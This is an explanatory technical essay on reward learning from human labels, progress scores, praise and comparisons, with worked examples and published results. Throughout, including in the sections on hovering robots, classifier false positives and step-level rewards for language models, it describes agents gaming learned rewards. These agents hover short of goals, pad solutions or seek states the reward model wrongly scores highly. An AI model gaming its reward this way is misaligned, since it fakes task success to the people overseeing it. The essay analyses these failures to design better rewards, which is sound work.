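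In a harder test, the demonstrator's hand circled the wrong place. The error was consistent, so a learner with enough examples could work out the right place. The table gives scores for different amounts of training data on two tasks, reaching to a goal and picking up an object and placing it at the goal.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Labels in total | Reaching | Pick and place |
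|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 8,000 | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.812 | 0.502 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 128,000 | 0.860 | 0.614 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 12.8 million | 0.930 | 0.784 |
| True reward | – | – | 0.957 | 0.903 |

The variety of tasks mattered more than the number of labels. The method did better with 128,000 labels spread over 1,280 tasks than with 800,000 labels on 80 tasks. The paper describes 8,000 labels as enough for a reasonable reward on the reaching tasks, but the resulting score of 0.495 is only about half of what the true reward achieves.

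The comparison with AIRL and imitation is lopsided, since those methods assume the demonstrations are good and had no training tasks that could correct this assumption. A program also generated all the behaviour and labels. Real people are less consistent, and somebody would have to provide correct rewards for many tasks. When the labelled states left out regions that the agent could reach, the method sometimes inferred a reward that the agent could exploit. Still, the results support the idea that behaviour can be informative even when it is very far from optimal. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the labelled rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks.

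### What labels determine

A label applies directly to a state. If a person labels lane 1 as bad, the label doesn't depend on how the steering works, how far ahead the person plans or how well they drive. Nobody has to infer rewards from actions, so there is no unknown potential-based term. An agent that retrains on the labelled lanes after the steering fault will still reach lane 3.

However, unlimited labels determine what the person would call each state, and this is the same as the reward only if the reward has just two levels. The four-lane road has two, but adding a crash gives it a third. Suppose a car in lane 2 can move to lane 3 now, with a probability $q$ of a crash that wrecks it, or wait one step and then move safely. The person labels every frame after a crash −1, so a wreck is worth −10, the same as sitting in lane 1 forever. The value of moving now is

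$$-1 + 0.9\left[10(1-q) - 10q\right] = 8 - 18q,$$

and the value of waiting is $-1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 6.2$. The agent should therefore move now whenever $q$ is below 0.1. It accepts almost a 10% chance of wrecking the car to save one step in the wrong lane. If the car could drive on in lane 3 after a single crashed frame, the labels would be even less help, because a certain crash would then be exactly as good as waiting.

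Demonstrations can contain the missing information. A driver who waits whenever the risk of a crash is above one in a thousand, and moves when it is lower, acts as if a crash were worth about −1,990. An algorithm can infer this value from recordings that include enough risky moments, provided that the driver judges the risks correctly. If the driver overestimates the risks, the algorithm will overestimate how much the driver dislikes crashes. A designer who uses labels can restore the difference by asking for graded scores or adding a hand-written crash penalty.

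Learning from labels also requires an assumption about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted their result about large losses from earlier work on corrupted rewards, in which an agent observes a distorted version of the true reward. An unreliable person's labels are one example. If the person could be wrong in any way at all, their labels would fit every reward function, just as behaviour does. The assumption that people usually call good states good is much easier to accept than the assumption that they plan nearly optimally. It also lets a few trusted labels rule out the driver who secretly hates lane 3. Occasional slips average out as the number of labels grows, but more labels won't correct a consistent error, such as one made because the person can't see the lane markings in shadow.

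Labels don't guarantee a correct reward for states unlike any in the training set. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues trained a network on the reward for each step of a task in which an agent steers past bouncing balls. They measured its distance from the true reward on a scale where 0 means equivalent, about 0.71 means unrelated and 1 means opposite. The distance was 0.028 on steps close to the training data, but 0.69 when the comparison included impossible steps, such as the agent jumping across the scene. A network trained on such jumps had a distance of only 0.014 in the same comparison, so the first network's error came from the gap in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues had deliberately chosen inputs that make this problem worse, and on a robot-arm task the distance rose less, from 0.05 to 0.18. The errors didn't hurt the trained agent in either task, presumably because it could never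 make an impossible jump, but errors on states that an agent can reach are more dangerous.

Demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined in some states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to continuous states and actions. It shows that, besides the potential-based term, the reward can take any value on states and actions that the expert's policy has no chance of reaching. Labels can cover such states more easily, because a person can label a photograph of a car in a ditch, whereas a demonstrator would have to drive into one.

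### Acting on a reward that is only partly known

Most methods deal with leftover ambiguity by choosing one of the rewards that fit and treating it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set, $\mathcal{R}$, and choosing the option $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;L(r, x).$$

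They point out that some existing methods can be interpreted this way. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is one, because its guarantee holds for every set of weights.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It accepts comparisons between policies or between trajectories, as well as demonstrations from experts whose returns are within a stated distance of the best possible. It calculates the largest and smallest strengths of preference among the reward functions that fit this data. Its estimate is the midpoint of that range, and the largest possible error is half the range's width.

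One test of Rob-ReL used a simulated three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. A fictional person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much more reward she would get from always steering right than from always steering left, which was actually 0.39. With six pieces of feedback, the possible answers ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

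Since the range includes zero, the feedback didn't show which policy Alice preferred. Rob-ReL's main advantage here is that it reports how little the data determine, so a designer knows to collect more before relying on the answer. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, which it may not be if an expert is worse than stated or Alice makes a mistake in a comparison. The experiment was also very small, and the algorithm received the exact policies and transition probabilities.

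The same approach could make binary labels safer. A designer could treat a label of −1 as "somewhere below zero" rather than as an exact number. The set of rewards consistent with the labels would then include some under which a wreck is far worse than lane 2, and others under which lane 2 is far worse. To rule out the second kind, the designer could ask the person whether they would rather spend an hour in lane 2 or wreck the car.

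## Whether a label measures reward, progress or long-run value

A person who labels a car in lane 2 as good or bad, when the goal is lane 3, has to decide whether the label measures reward, progress or long-run value. If it measures reward, lane 2 is as bad as lane 1, because both are the wrong lane. If it measures progress, which is how much of the task is done, the car is halfway between 0 (two moves from lane 3) and 1 (in lane 3). If it measures value, the car's prospects are nearly as good as they can be, because a competent driver will reach lane 3 on the next step.

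| Lane | Reward | Progress | Value under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 | +1 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.5 | 8 |

Unlike value, progress doesn't depend on who is driving: lane 2 scores 0.5 even for a car that never leaves it.

A reinforcement learning algorithm adds up the numbers it receives, which is correct only if they are rewards. A value already includes future rewards, so adding up values counts the same reward many times. This mistake does no harm on the four-lane road, because lane 3 has the highest number in every column and the road never ends, but it can ruin training on a task that ends at the goal.

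### A robot that hovers short of the goal

Suppose a robot is putting a book on a shelf, and the episode ends when the book is in place. A model scores progress from 0 to 1, and at each step the robot receives the score of the state it moves into. The discount factor is 0.99. A robot that holds the book just short of the shelf forever, at a score of 0.9, earns

$$0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.99^2 \times 0.9 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1-0.99} = 90.$$

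A robot that finishes earns 1, once. The better the agent is at maximising its reward, the more reliably it will avoid finishing.

Rewarding changes in progress fixes this. If $P(s)$ is the progress score of state $s$, the robot receives $0.99\,P(s') - P(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Hovering at 0.9 now earns $0.99 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.009$ at each step, or −0.9 in total. Finishing from 0.9 earns $0.99 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0.09$.

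This reward is potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential, plus a bonus at the goal. To leave the optimal policies unchanged, shaping has to give the final state a potential of zero, so the last step would give $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$. The robot receives 0.09 instead, which is 0.99 more. In effect, it is learning a task that gives a reward of 0.99 for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else, and the shaping only helps it learn. Starting from a score of 0, a robot that finishes in $N$ steps collects a discounted total of $0.99^N$, which is 0.90 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred, so the best policy is to finish as soon as possible.

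As with any potential, wrong scores in the middle of the task can only slow learning. Mistakes in states where an episode can end are more serious. Suppose dropping the book also ends the episode, and the model gives a dropped book a score of 0.6. A robot that drops it after five steps collects $0.99^5 \times 0.6 \approx 0.57$, while one that shelves it after 60 steps collects $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. A designer should check the scores of final states first, and can set the failures to zero by hand.

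Some models predict the change directly from an image before the action and another after it, an output that Zhang and colleagues call a progress delta. Predictions of this kind need not cancel when the robot undoes its work. If a model gives +0.3 for picking up the book and −0.2 for putting it back, a robot that alternates between the two collects

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.99 \times 0.2}{1-0.99^2} \approx 5.1,$$

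which is more than it could get by finishing under the earlier scheme. Subtracting one state's score from another's avoids this problem.

### What people mean by praise

A designer must know what the labels measure to choose the right formula. This is uncertain when people praise or criticise an agent as it learns. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assumed that trainers already consider an action's later effects when they give feedback. For example, a trainer who sees a Tetris player drop a piece in a bad place will press the "bad" key without waiting for the stack to reach the top. On this assumption, the feedback measures something like the long-run value of the action.

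Their method, TAMER, fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ to the feedback and always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, so it works like reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero. People judge actions in TAMER, whereas they judged states in Hilleli and El-Yaniv's work. People take time to react, so in a task with an action every 150 milliseconds, TAMER spreads the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

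Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. An ordinary reinforcement learning method cleared 5 by that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that search directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Human feedback was therefore very effective for learning quickly but much less so for reaching the highest score.

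Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, then tested what happens when an agent does add up the feedback. In earlier Tetris and mountain car experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative feedback overall, including eight whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game. In mountain car, a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone trained new agents on reward models fitted to the feedback of 19 mountain car trainers, one agent per model. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents they watched drove in loops that earned positive reward and never reached the top.

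Those trainers had worked with TAMER agents, and might have given different feedback to an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran another experiment, in which people taught a simulated robot to find water in a small maze. Each robot kept a single discount factor throughout. The robots still did worse as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models that people produced, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

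The problem largely disappeared when reaching the water sent the robot back to the start instead of ending the task. The robot could then go on earning praise after it succeeded, and every discount factor below 1 gave about the same success rate. But robots trained with a discount factor of 0.99 adapted better when Knox and Stone blocked their usual route. Among robots that had learned the task, 9 of 19 trained with 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with one of 14 trained with 0.9 and none trained with lower values. Looking further ahead had helped robots learn something about the goal rather than only a route to it.

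This remedy has limits. When Knox and Stone replaced planning over the whole maze with updates concentrated near the robot, as in many methods for larger problems, robots took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 when planning over the whole maze. Restarting also wouldn't stop the robot from hovering in the bookshelf example. If the robot advances by 0.1 per step and starts again after each success, its total from a score of 0.9 is about 55, well below the 90 it gets from hovering. The total is lower because a progress score is low at the start of each attempt, whereas praise for every useful move is high all along the route.

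### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

TAMER's assumption is also questionable, because people may judge an action against what the agent usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without walking on green squares. For two episodes, the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

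| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the first step of the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through green | +9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the other two groups criticised. No fixed reward function can reproduce this pattern. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback measures an action's advantage over the agent's current behaviour. This would also explain why trainers give less praise once an agent has learned a good action, though they may also be getting tired.

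The results fit this account only partly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has neither improved nor got worse, so its advantage is zero, but participants who saw this gave the lowest average rating. They may have judged the dog against the best route as well as its past behaviour. The difference between the last two groups in the table wasn't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that earlier behaviour can change the sign of a rating.

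MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, has no reward model. It uses each piece of feedback $f$ to change the policy's parameters directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy alone. If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a real robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They also found that a TAMER agent could unlearn a behaviour when a trainer's praise tapered off.

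*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compares a variant of COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10-by-10 grid. The COACH variant and Q-learning did well whether the feedback consisted of rewards, advice about the right action or advantages. TAMER did poorly with plain rewards, as expected of an agent that looks only one step ahead. It also did poorly with advantages, although it had handled them in other experiments.

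Labelling recorded states avoids some of this problem, because a person who labels shuffled frames can't tell whether the agent has improved. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's instructor labelled frames while the agent drove, but "Is the car in the second lane from the right?" has the same answer whoever is driving, so the instructor had little room to judge more strictly as the agent improved. A vaguer question, such as whether the car is driving well, would leave much more room for that.

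### Progress that one image doesn't show

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw a curve over the video of a robot's attempt instead of giving separate labels. The curve rises as the robot gets closer to completing the task and falls when it gets further away. A single drawing gives every frame a score, and a person can show a setback without deciding whether each frame is a success. A designer can fit a model to the scores, or use only their order because people may draw the same amount of progress at different heights on different videos.

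The designer can safely use the score as the reward at each step if every episode has a fixed length and the robot stays at the goal once it gets there, because a robot at the goal receives 1 per step and one hovering nearby receives only 0.9. If success ends the episode, the robot can collect more total reward by hovering, because reaching the goal stops the reward.

A curve drawn over a video also uses information that a single frame may not contain. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must move several objects, where picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first, even though the task is further along. If the correct scores are 0.1 and 0.6 and the two frames look identical, a model trained with squared error will predict their average, 0.35, for both. More labels won't help, because the missing information is in earlier frames.

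Many methods avoid human scores by assuming that later frames of a successful demonstration show more progress. Zhang and colleagues object that progress is uneven. A robot may spend ten seconds lining up a part and then complete most of the task in one movement, and time also passes while a robot is stuck.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a model that has a memory of earlier frames. The model predicts a probability for each level of progress, so it can represent "either 0.1 or 0.6" without averaging the two. It then outputs the likely level closest to its previous estimate. The training data contain about 15.7 hours of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. On the parcel task, the model's estimates were more accurate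 than those of SARM, an earlier progress model, and ordered the moments of an attempt better.

However, the scores for mistakes are partly a convention, and Wang and colleagues describe them as a proxy. During a mistake, the target score falls no faster than it had been rising just before. The bottle recordings contain 400 mistakes that last about 1.8 seconds on average, so a typical mistake cancels no more than about 1.8 seconds of earlier progress. That seems reasonable for a missed grasp, but too little for a bottle that has rolled under the table.

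If the reward model has memory, an agent that sees only the current image may be unable to predict its reward. For example, the reward for picking up an object may depend on how many objects the robot has already moved. The agent then needs that count, or a memory of its own, as part of its state. With that addition, rewarding changes in progress works as before.

### Five levels or just success and failure

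Progress scores take more thought to give than success labels, so they are worth the effort only if they produce better agents. *RoboReward* tests whether they do on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers used the simulator to label videos of whole attempts in three ways: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and progress in five levels. They fine-tuned the same vision-language model, which processes images and text, on each kind of label and used its predictions as the reward to train a robot policy further.

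Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress improved nearly as fast as policies trained on the true success signal, while those trained on predicted success improved much more slowly. The continuous scale worked no better than the five levels, which the researchers preferred because people can apply them more consistently. Across versions of the five-level model, the correlation between a version's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83.

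The true success signal worked well, so the trouble with predicted success came from the predictions. A likely explanation is that a wrong success label turns the best reward into the worst, while an error of one level changes the reward by only a quarter of the range. The experiment used three random seeds per condition, and a program produced the labels. People would probably disagree about levels more often than about success, which could reduce the advantage of using levels.

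Each attempt received a single score at the end, so the robot gained nothing by hovering. But a single progress score can still rank a policy that never finishes the task above one that usually does. A policy that always stops at level 4 averages 4, while one that finishes (level 5) 70% of the time and otherwise fails at level 1 averages $0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 3.8$. A designer who cares mostly about completion should make the step from level 4 to level 5 larger than the others.

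People can also compare two states or attempts instead of scoring each one. According to Zhang and colleagues, comparisons are usually easier to collect than accurate scores, but somebody still has to convert them into a reward. The usual conversion gives A and B scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ and assumes that a person prefers A with probability $e^{r_A}/(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})$, so a person prefers the option that scores 1 higher about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the comparisons don't determine whether a state's reward is above or below zero. Scores of 0.9 for hovering and 1 for finishing fit the same comparisons as −0.1 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever totals 90 and finishing totals 1 under the first pair of scores, while under the second they total −10 and 0. A designer who learns rewards from comparisons therefore has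 to fix the zero point separately if the agent can end the task.

### Labels for the steps of a solution

The same distinction matters when researchers train language models to solve mathematical problems, where a person can judge each step of a written solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 such labels. People marked each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The labels mainly measure whether a step is correct, which is closer to "good now" than to progress or value, because a correct step may not bring the solution any closer to the answer.

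Lightman and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. They used the score to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in a smaller, better controlled experiment. The main result shows that step labels help to choose among finished solutions, but not that they make a good reward for training the model that writes the solutions.

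Adding up the step scores would bring back the hovering problem. If every step has a 0.98 probability of being correct, a 10-step solution scores 9.8 and a 20-step solution scores 19.6, so a model can raise its reward by padding. Multiplying the scores gives about 0.82 for 10 steps and 0.67 for 20, which slightly favours short solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that language models trained on summed step scores learned to exploit high-scoring steps. Training was more stable when the researchers valued a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps.

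Having people label each step is expensive, so many researchers generate the labels automatically. They let a model complete the solution several times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. This number estimates the step's value under that model's policy. It can be high for a wrong step that the model usually corrects later, or low for a correct step if the rest of the problem is hard. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) found that models trained on such estimates were worse at locating mistakes than models trained on judgements of each step by people or by another language model.

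*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025), the paper on one of the best-known reasoning models, reports that its researchers tried step rewards but abandoned them for large-scale training. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, intermediate correctness is hard to judge, and the agent learns to exploit the reward model. The researchers instead rewarded correct final answers, which a program can check for many mathematical problems. They still considered step scores useful for ranking finished answers, a use Lightman and colleagues had tested. In robotics, Zhang and colleagues describe rapid growth in progress models up to 2026, driven by the rarity of success on long tasks.

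## What happens when an agent optimises a learned reward

A reward model's held-out accuracy applies only to the kinds of states in the labelled collection, and training can take the agent well away from them. The agent moves more or less at random at first, but training leads it to the states where the model's output is highest. If the model is wrong about those states, the agent earns high reward without doing what the person wanted.

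Most of the harm comes from false positives, which are failures the model scores as successes. Suppose the reward network for the four-lane road wrongly outputs +1 for lane 1. A car that starts there collects 10 by staying and only $1 - 0.9 + 8.1 = 8.2$ by driving to lane 3, so its best policy is to stay in the wrong lane. Now suppose the network makes the opposite mistake, a false negative, and outputs −1 for lane 3 wherever the road is in shade. The other lanes also get −1 there, so the car has no reason to leave lane 3. False negatives do serious harm only if they cover nearly all the successes an agent can reach, leaving it almost no reward to find.

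False positives are also more common than you would expect from a classifier's accuracy, because real successes are rare while a robot is learning. Suppose a robot visits 100,000 states, of which 100 are real successes, and its classifier recognises 95% of successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. The classifier flags 95 real successes and 999 of the 99,900 failures, so fewer than 9% of the flagged states are successes. On a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, the same classifier would have an accuracy of 97%, equal to that of Hilleli and El-Yaniv's lane network.

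Random errors would act mostly as noise, but if the 999 errors share a cause, such as the arm blocking the camera's view, the robot can learn to produce them reliably. These false positives may also be easier to reach than a real success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a false positive ten steps away is worth 0.90, while a real success sixty steps away is worth 0.55. A robot that learns this difference will go to the false positive on every attempt, and the share of real successes among the flagged states will fall to zero even though the classifier hasn't changed.

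A reward model can have false positives even if every label is correct. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward model for moving around a square map. The first labelled examples were neutral states in the lower left and good states at a goal further up and to the right. The model extended this pattern past the goal and gave its highest scores to the upper right corner. Singh and colleagues point out that a fixed set of labels rules out such errors only if its examples of failure cover the entire state space, and it isn't possible to photograph every kind of failure.

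### Treating the agent's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, get the failures from the agent instead. In their method, VICE, a person supplies only examples of success, such as images of the finished task. The system then repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the system records the states it visits.
2. A classifier trains to tell the person's examples from the agent's states.
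3. The agent updates its policy, using the classifier to compute the reward.

A simplified calculation shows why this removes false positives. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of the person's examples and the agent's states. If one kind of state makes up a share $a$ of the examples and a share $b$ of the agent's states, a classifier trained with cross-entropy should output $a/(a+b)$ for it. False positives never appear among the examples, so $a = 0$ and the output drops to zero once the agent starts visiting them. The agent's real successes are also labelled as failures, but the person's examples keep the output for them above zero. Even when successes are as common among the agent's states as among the examples, so that $a = b$, the output is 0.5.

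By the same calculation, if the examples leave out some kind of success, such as a book in a slot that none of the photographs show, $a$ is zero there too, and the classifier learns to treat that success as a failure.

Using the agent's states in this way makes VICE a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and its classifier has the same form as the discriminator in adversarial IRL. The difference is in what the person has to show. Fu and colleagues describe a task in terms of an event, such as the robot being at its goal. Ordinary IRL corresponds to an expert who makes the event happen at every step, so it needs full demonstrations. VICE also allows for an event that has to happen only once, in which case examples of the outcome are enough. If $p$ is the probability that the event happens now, the action-value for such a task is

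$$Q(s,a) = \log\left(p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]\right),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens now or later. This fits tasks that have an end. With event probabilities written by hand, a simulated arm threw a block to within 0.25 of its target at the closest point, compared with 0.36 when the event had to happen at every step.

The formula can be misleading when $p$ reflects uncertainty about what an image shows. If a robot stays for ten steps in a state with $p = 0.5$, the formula gives a probability of $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$ that the event has happened at least once. But if the ten images are nearly identical, they are probably all successes or all failures, and the true probability is about 0.5.

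Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from a random policy. They also trained agents on the true success signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version in which the event has to happen once.

| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
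|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a goal on four legs | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push a cylinder to a goal | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started 3 metres from its goal and, with the fixed classifier, ended up further away on average. Distance to the goal is a good measure because it doesn't depend on the reward model. VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks, probably because its reward rises as the agent approaches the goal, while the true signal is zero until the agent gets there. But on the crawling task, results with the true signal varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

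### Asking about the highest-scoring states

VICE needs many success examples. According to Singh and colleagues, it also needs millions of practice steps, because it learns only from the agent's most recent behaviour. They adapted VICE for real robots and added active queries. At fixed intervals, the system selects the state with the highest predicted probability of success among those visited since the last query, and a person labels whether it is a success.

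In active learning, a person usually labels the examples the model is least sure of. Singh and colleagues tried this and found it didn't work very well, because the classifier needs to avoid false positives, which are among the high-scoring states, rather than be accurate everywhere. In the example with 100,000 states, querying 50 random states would have only about a 40% chance of finding a false positive. If the person judged 50 of the 1,094 flagged states instead, about 46 would be false positives.

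If the person confirms that a queried state is a success, the combined method adds it to the success examples. It doesn't need to store rejected states separately, because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure. The confirmed states also help with VICE's weakness, since they can include kinds of success that the original photographs left out.

Singh and colleagues also drew the classifier's failure examples from all of the robot's stored experience, so the robot can learn from old attempts. They trained the classifier on blends of two images as well, with labels blended in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% success and 30% failure gets a label of 0.7. This makes the output change more gradually from failure to success, which rewards the robot for getting closer.

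The first tests used three simulated tasks, with ten initial success images per task and five training runs per method. On pushing a mug onto a coaster, VICE and the combined method succeeded in every run, while queries alone and the fixed classifier succeeded only in some. On the harder task of opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, the combined method reached a success rate of nearly 100%, VICE and queries alone each failed in some runs, and the fixed classifier almost always failed. The combined method also did best at picking up a tennis ball and holding it 20 cm above the table.

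Agents trained on the true success signal also did badly on the door and ball tasks, so some of the improvement on these tasks probably comes from a smoother reward, which makes success easier to find, rather than from removing false positives.

The person supplied 80 success images for each of the three real tasks. The robot learned from camera images alone, and the table gives its success rate over ten trials after training.

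| Real task | Queries | Practice | Fixed classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

These rates count physical results, such as whether the mug was completely on the coaster, so a robot couldn't do well just by exploiting the classifier's errors. The fixed classifier never produced a working policy. Each remedy alone solved the cloth task but failed completely on one of the other two tasks, while the combination worked on all three. The person answered queries about at most 0.4% of the states the robot visited.

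Ten trials are too few to establish that a robot is reliable. One with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten about one time in twenty. The methods with queries also received more labels than the fixed classifier. A fairer comparison would have given the fixed classifier another 25 to 75 labels, chosen before training. Still, 25 queries raised VICE's success rate on the mug task from 0% to 100%, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

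Singh and colleagues acknowledge that about 50 queries per task is still a burden on the user. They suggest that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty could reduce the number of queries, and that a classifier trained on many tasks might need fewer examples of each new task.

### Recording false positives before training

A person can also look for false positives before the robot finds them. In HIL-SERL, the system that learned to assemble a computer motherboard, Luo and colleagues had an operator steer the robot through the task and press a button when it succeeded. For some tasks, the operator then recorded extra examples of states the classifier got wrong. A memory card resting on its slot, for instance, can look much like a fully inserted one.

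The classifiers were between 95% and 99% accurate, depending on the task, and the trained robots succeeded in every test attempt. This is somewhat surprising, because a classifier can make a mistake at every step, and inserting a memory card takes up to 100 steps. If a classifier mistook 1% of failed frames for successes, independently of one another, a failed 100-step attempt would still have a 63% chance of earning a reward, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. Real errors tend to occur together in similar frames, so many failed attempts would contain no errors, but a robot could learn to repeat the few that contain many.

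Demonstrations and corrections probably helped to prevent this. Half of each training batch came from a store of human demonstrations and corrections, which kept the robot's behaviour close to what the classifier had trained on. The operator also watched the robot practise and could take over when it got into a bad state. Luo and colleagues didn't test the robots with a worse classifier, so their results don't show how much the extra false positives mattered. They also didn't use a classifier for every task. When the robot whipped a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged each attempt at the end.

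### Labelling states that the agent has only imagined

VICE and active queries correct a false positive only after the agent has visited it. That is fine for a mug, but a car shouldn't have to drive off a cliff before someone labels the result. Reddy and colleagues therefore ask a person to label imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of the environment from recorded movements. It then searches for imagined trajectories of four kinds:

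- those with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal false positives;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add unsafe states to the training set;
- those on which several reward models disagree most;
- those least like anything the person has labelled.

The person labels each state as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward models retrain, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied. For each kind of query, the search looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

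$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how well the trajectory fits that kind and $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the environment model. A small $\lambda$ allows strange but informative trajectories, and a large one keeps them realistic. In a car racing game, images from a search without this restriction were hard to interpret, so Reddy and colleagues allowed only trajectories that the environment model considered possible.

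The reward is the average of the three labels' values, weighted by their predicted probabilities. In the navigation task, good counted as 1, neutral as 0 and unsafe as −10. A state with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore gets $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so an agent would stay in a neutral state rather than enter it.

In this task, the agent started in the lower left corner of the map during training and in the upper right, next to a trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which collected labels only for states the agent had reached, didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

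The test favoured imagined queries by design, because an agent that starts in the lower left rarely gets near the trap. ReQueST did no better than the other methods when the test began in the same corner as training, or on a digit-recognition task without a change in the data. It outperformed them in the car racing game, even though the starting conditions never changed. The queries with the highest predicted reward exposed the error in the upper right corner of the map, but removing them didn't reduce performance on the navigation task. This suggests that other queries can correct false positives too. A program supplied all the labels in these experiments.

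Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, and in one version it also had to avoid falling off the edge. Contractors first explored the arena as safely as they could, and a neural network learned from the recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. One contractor then drew reward curves for 500 random clips generated by this network. Another 200 clips showed what the resulting reward model scored highest or lowest.

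In the arena with an edge, the whole process led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of these falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues expect more careful exploration to bring the number close to zero. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

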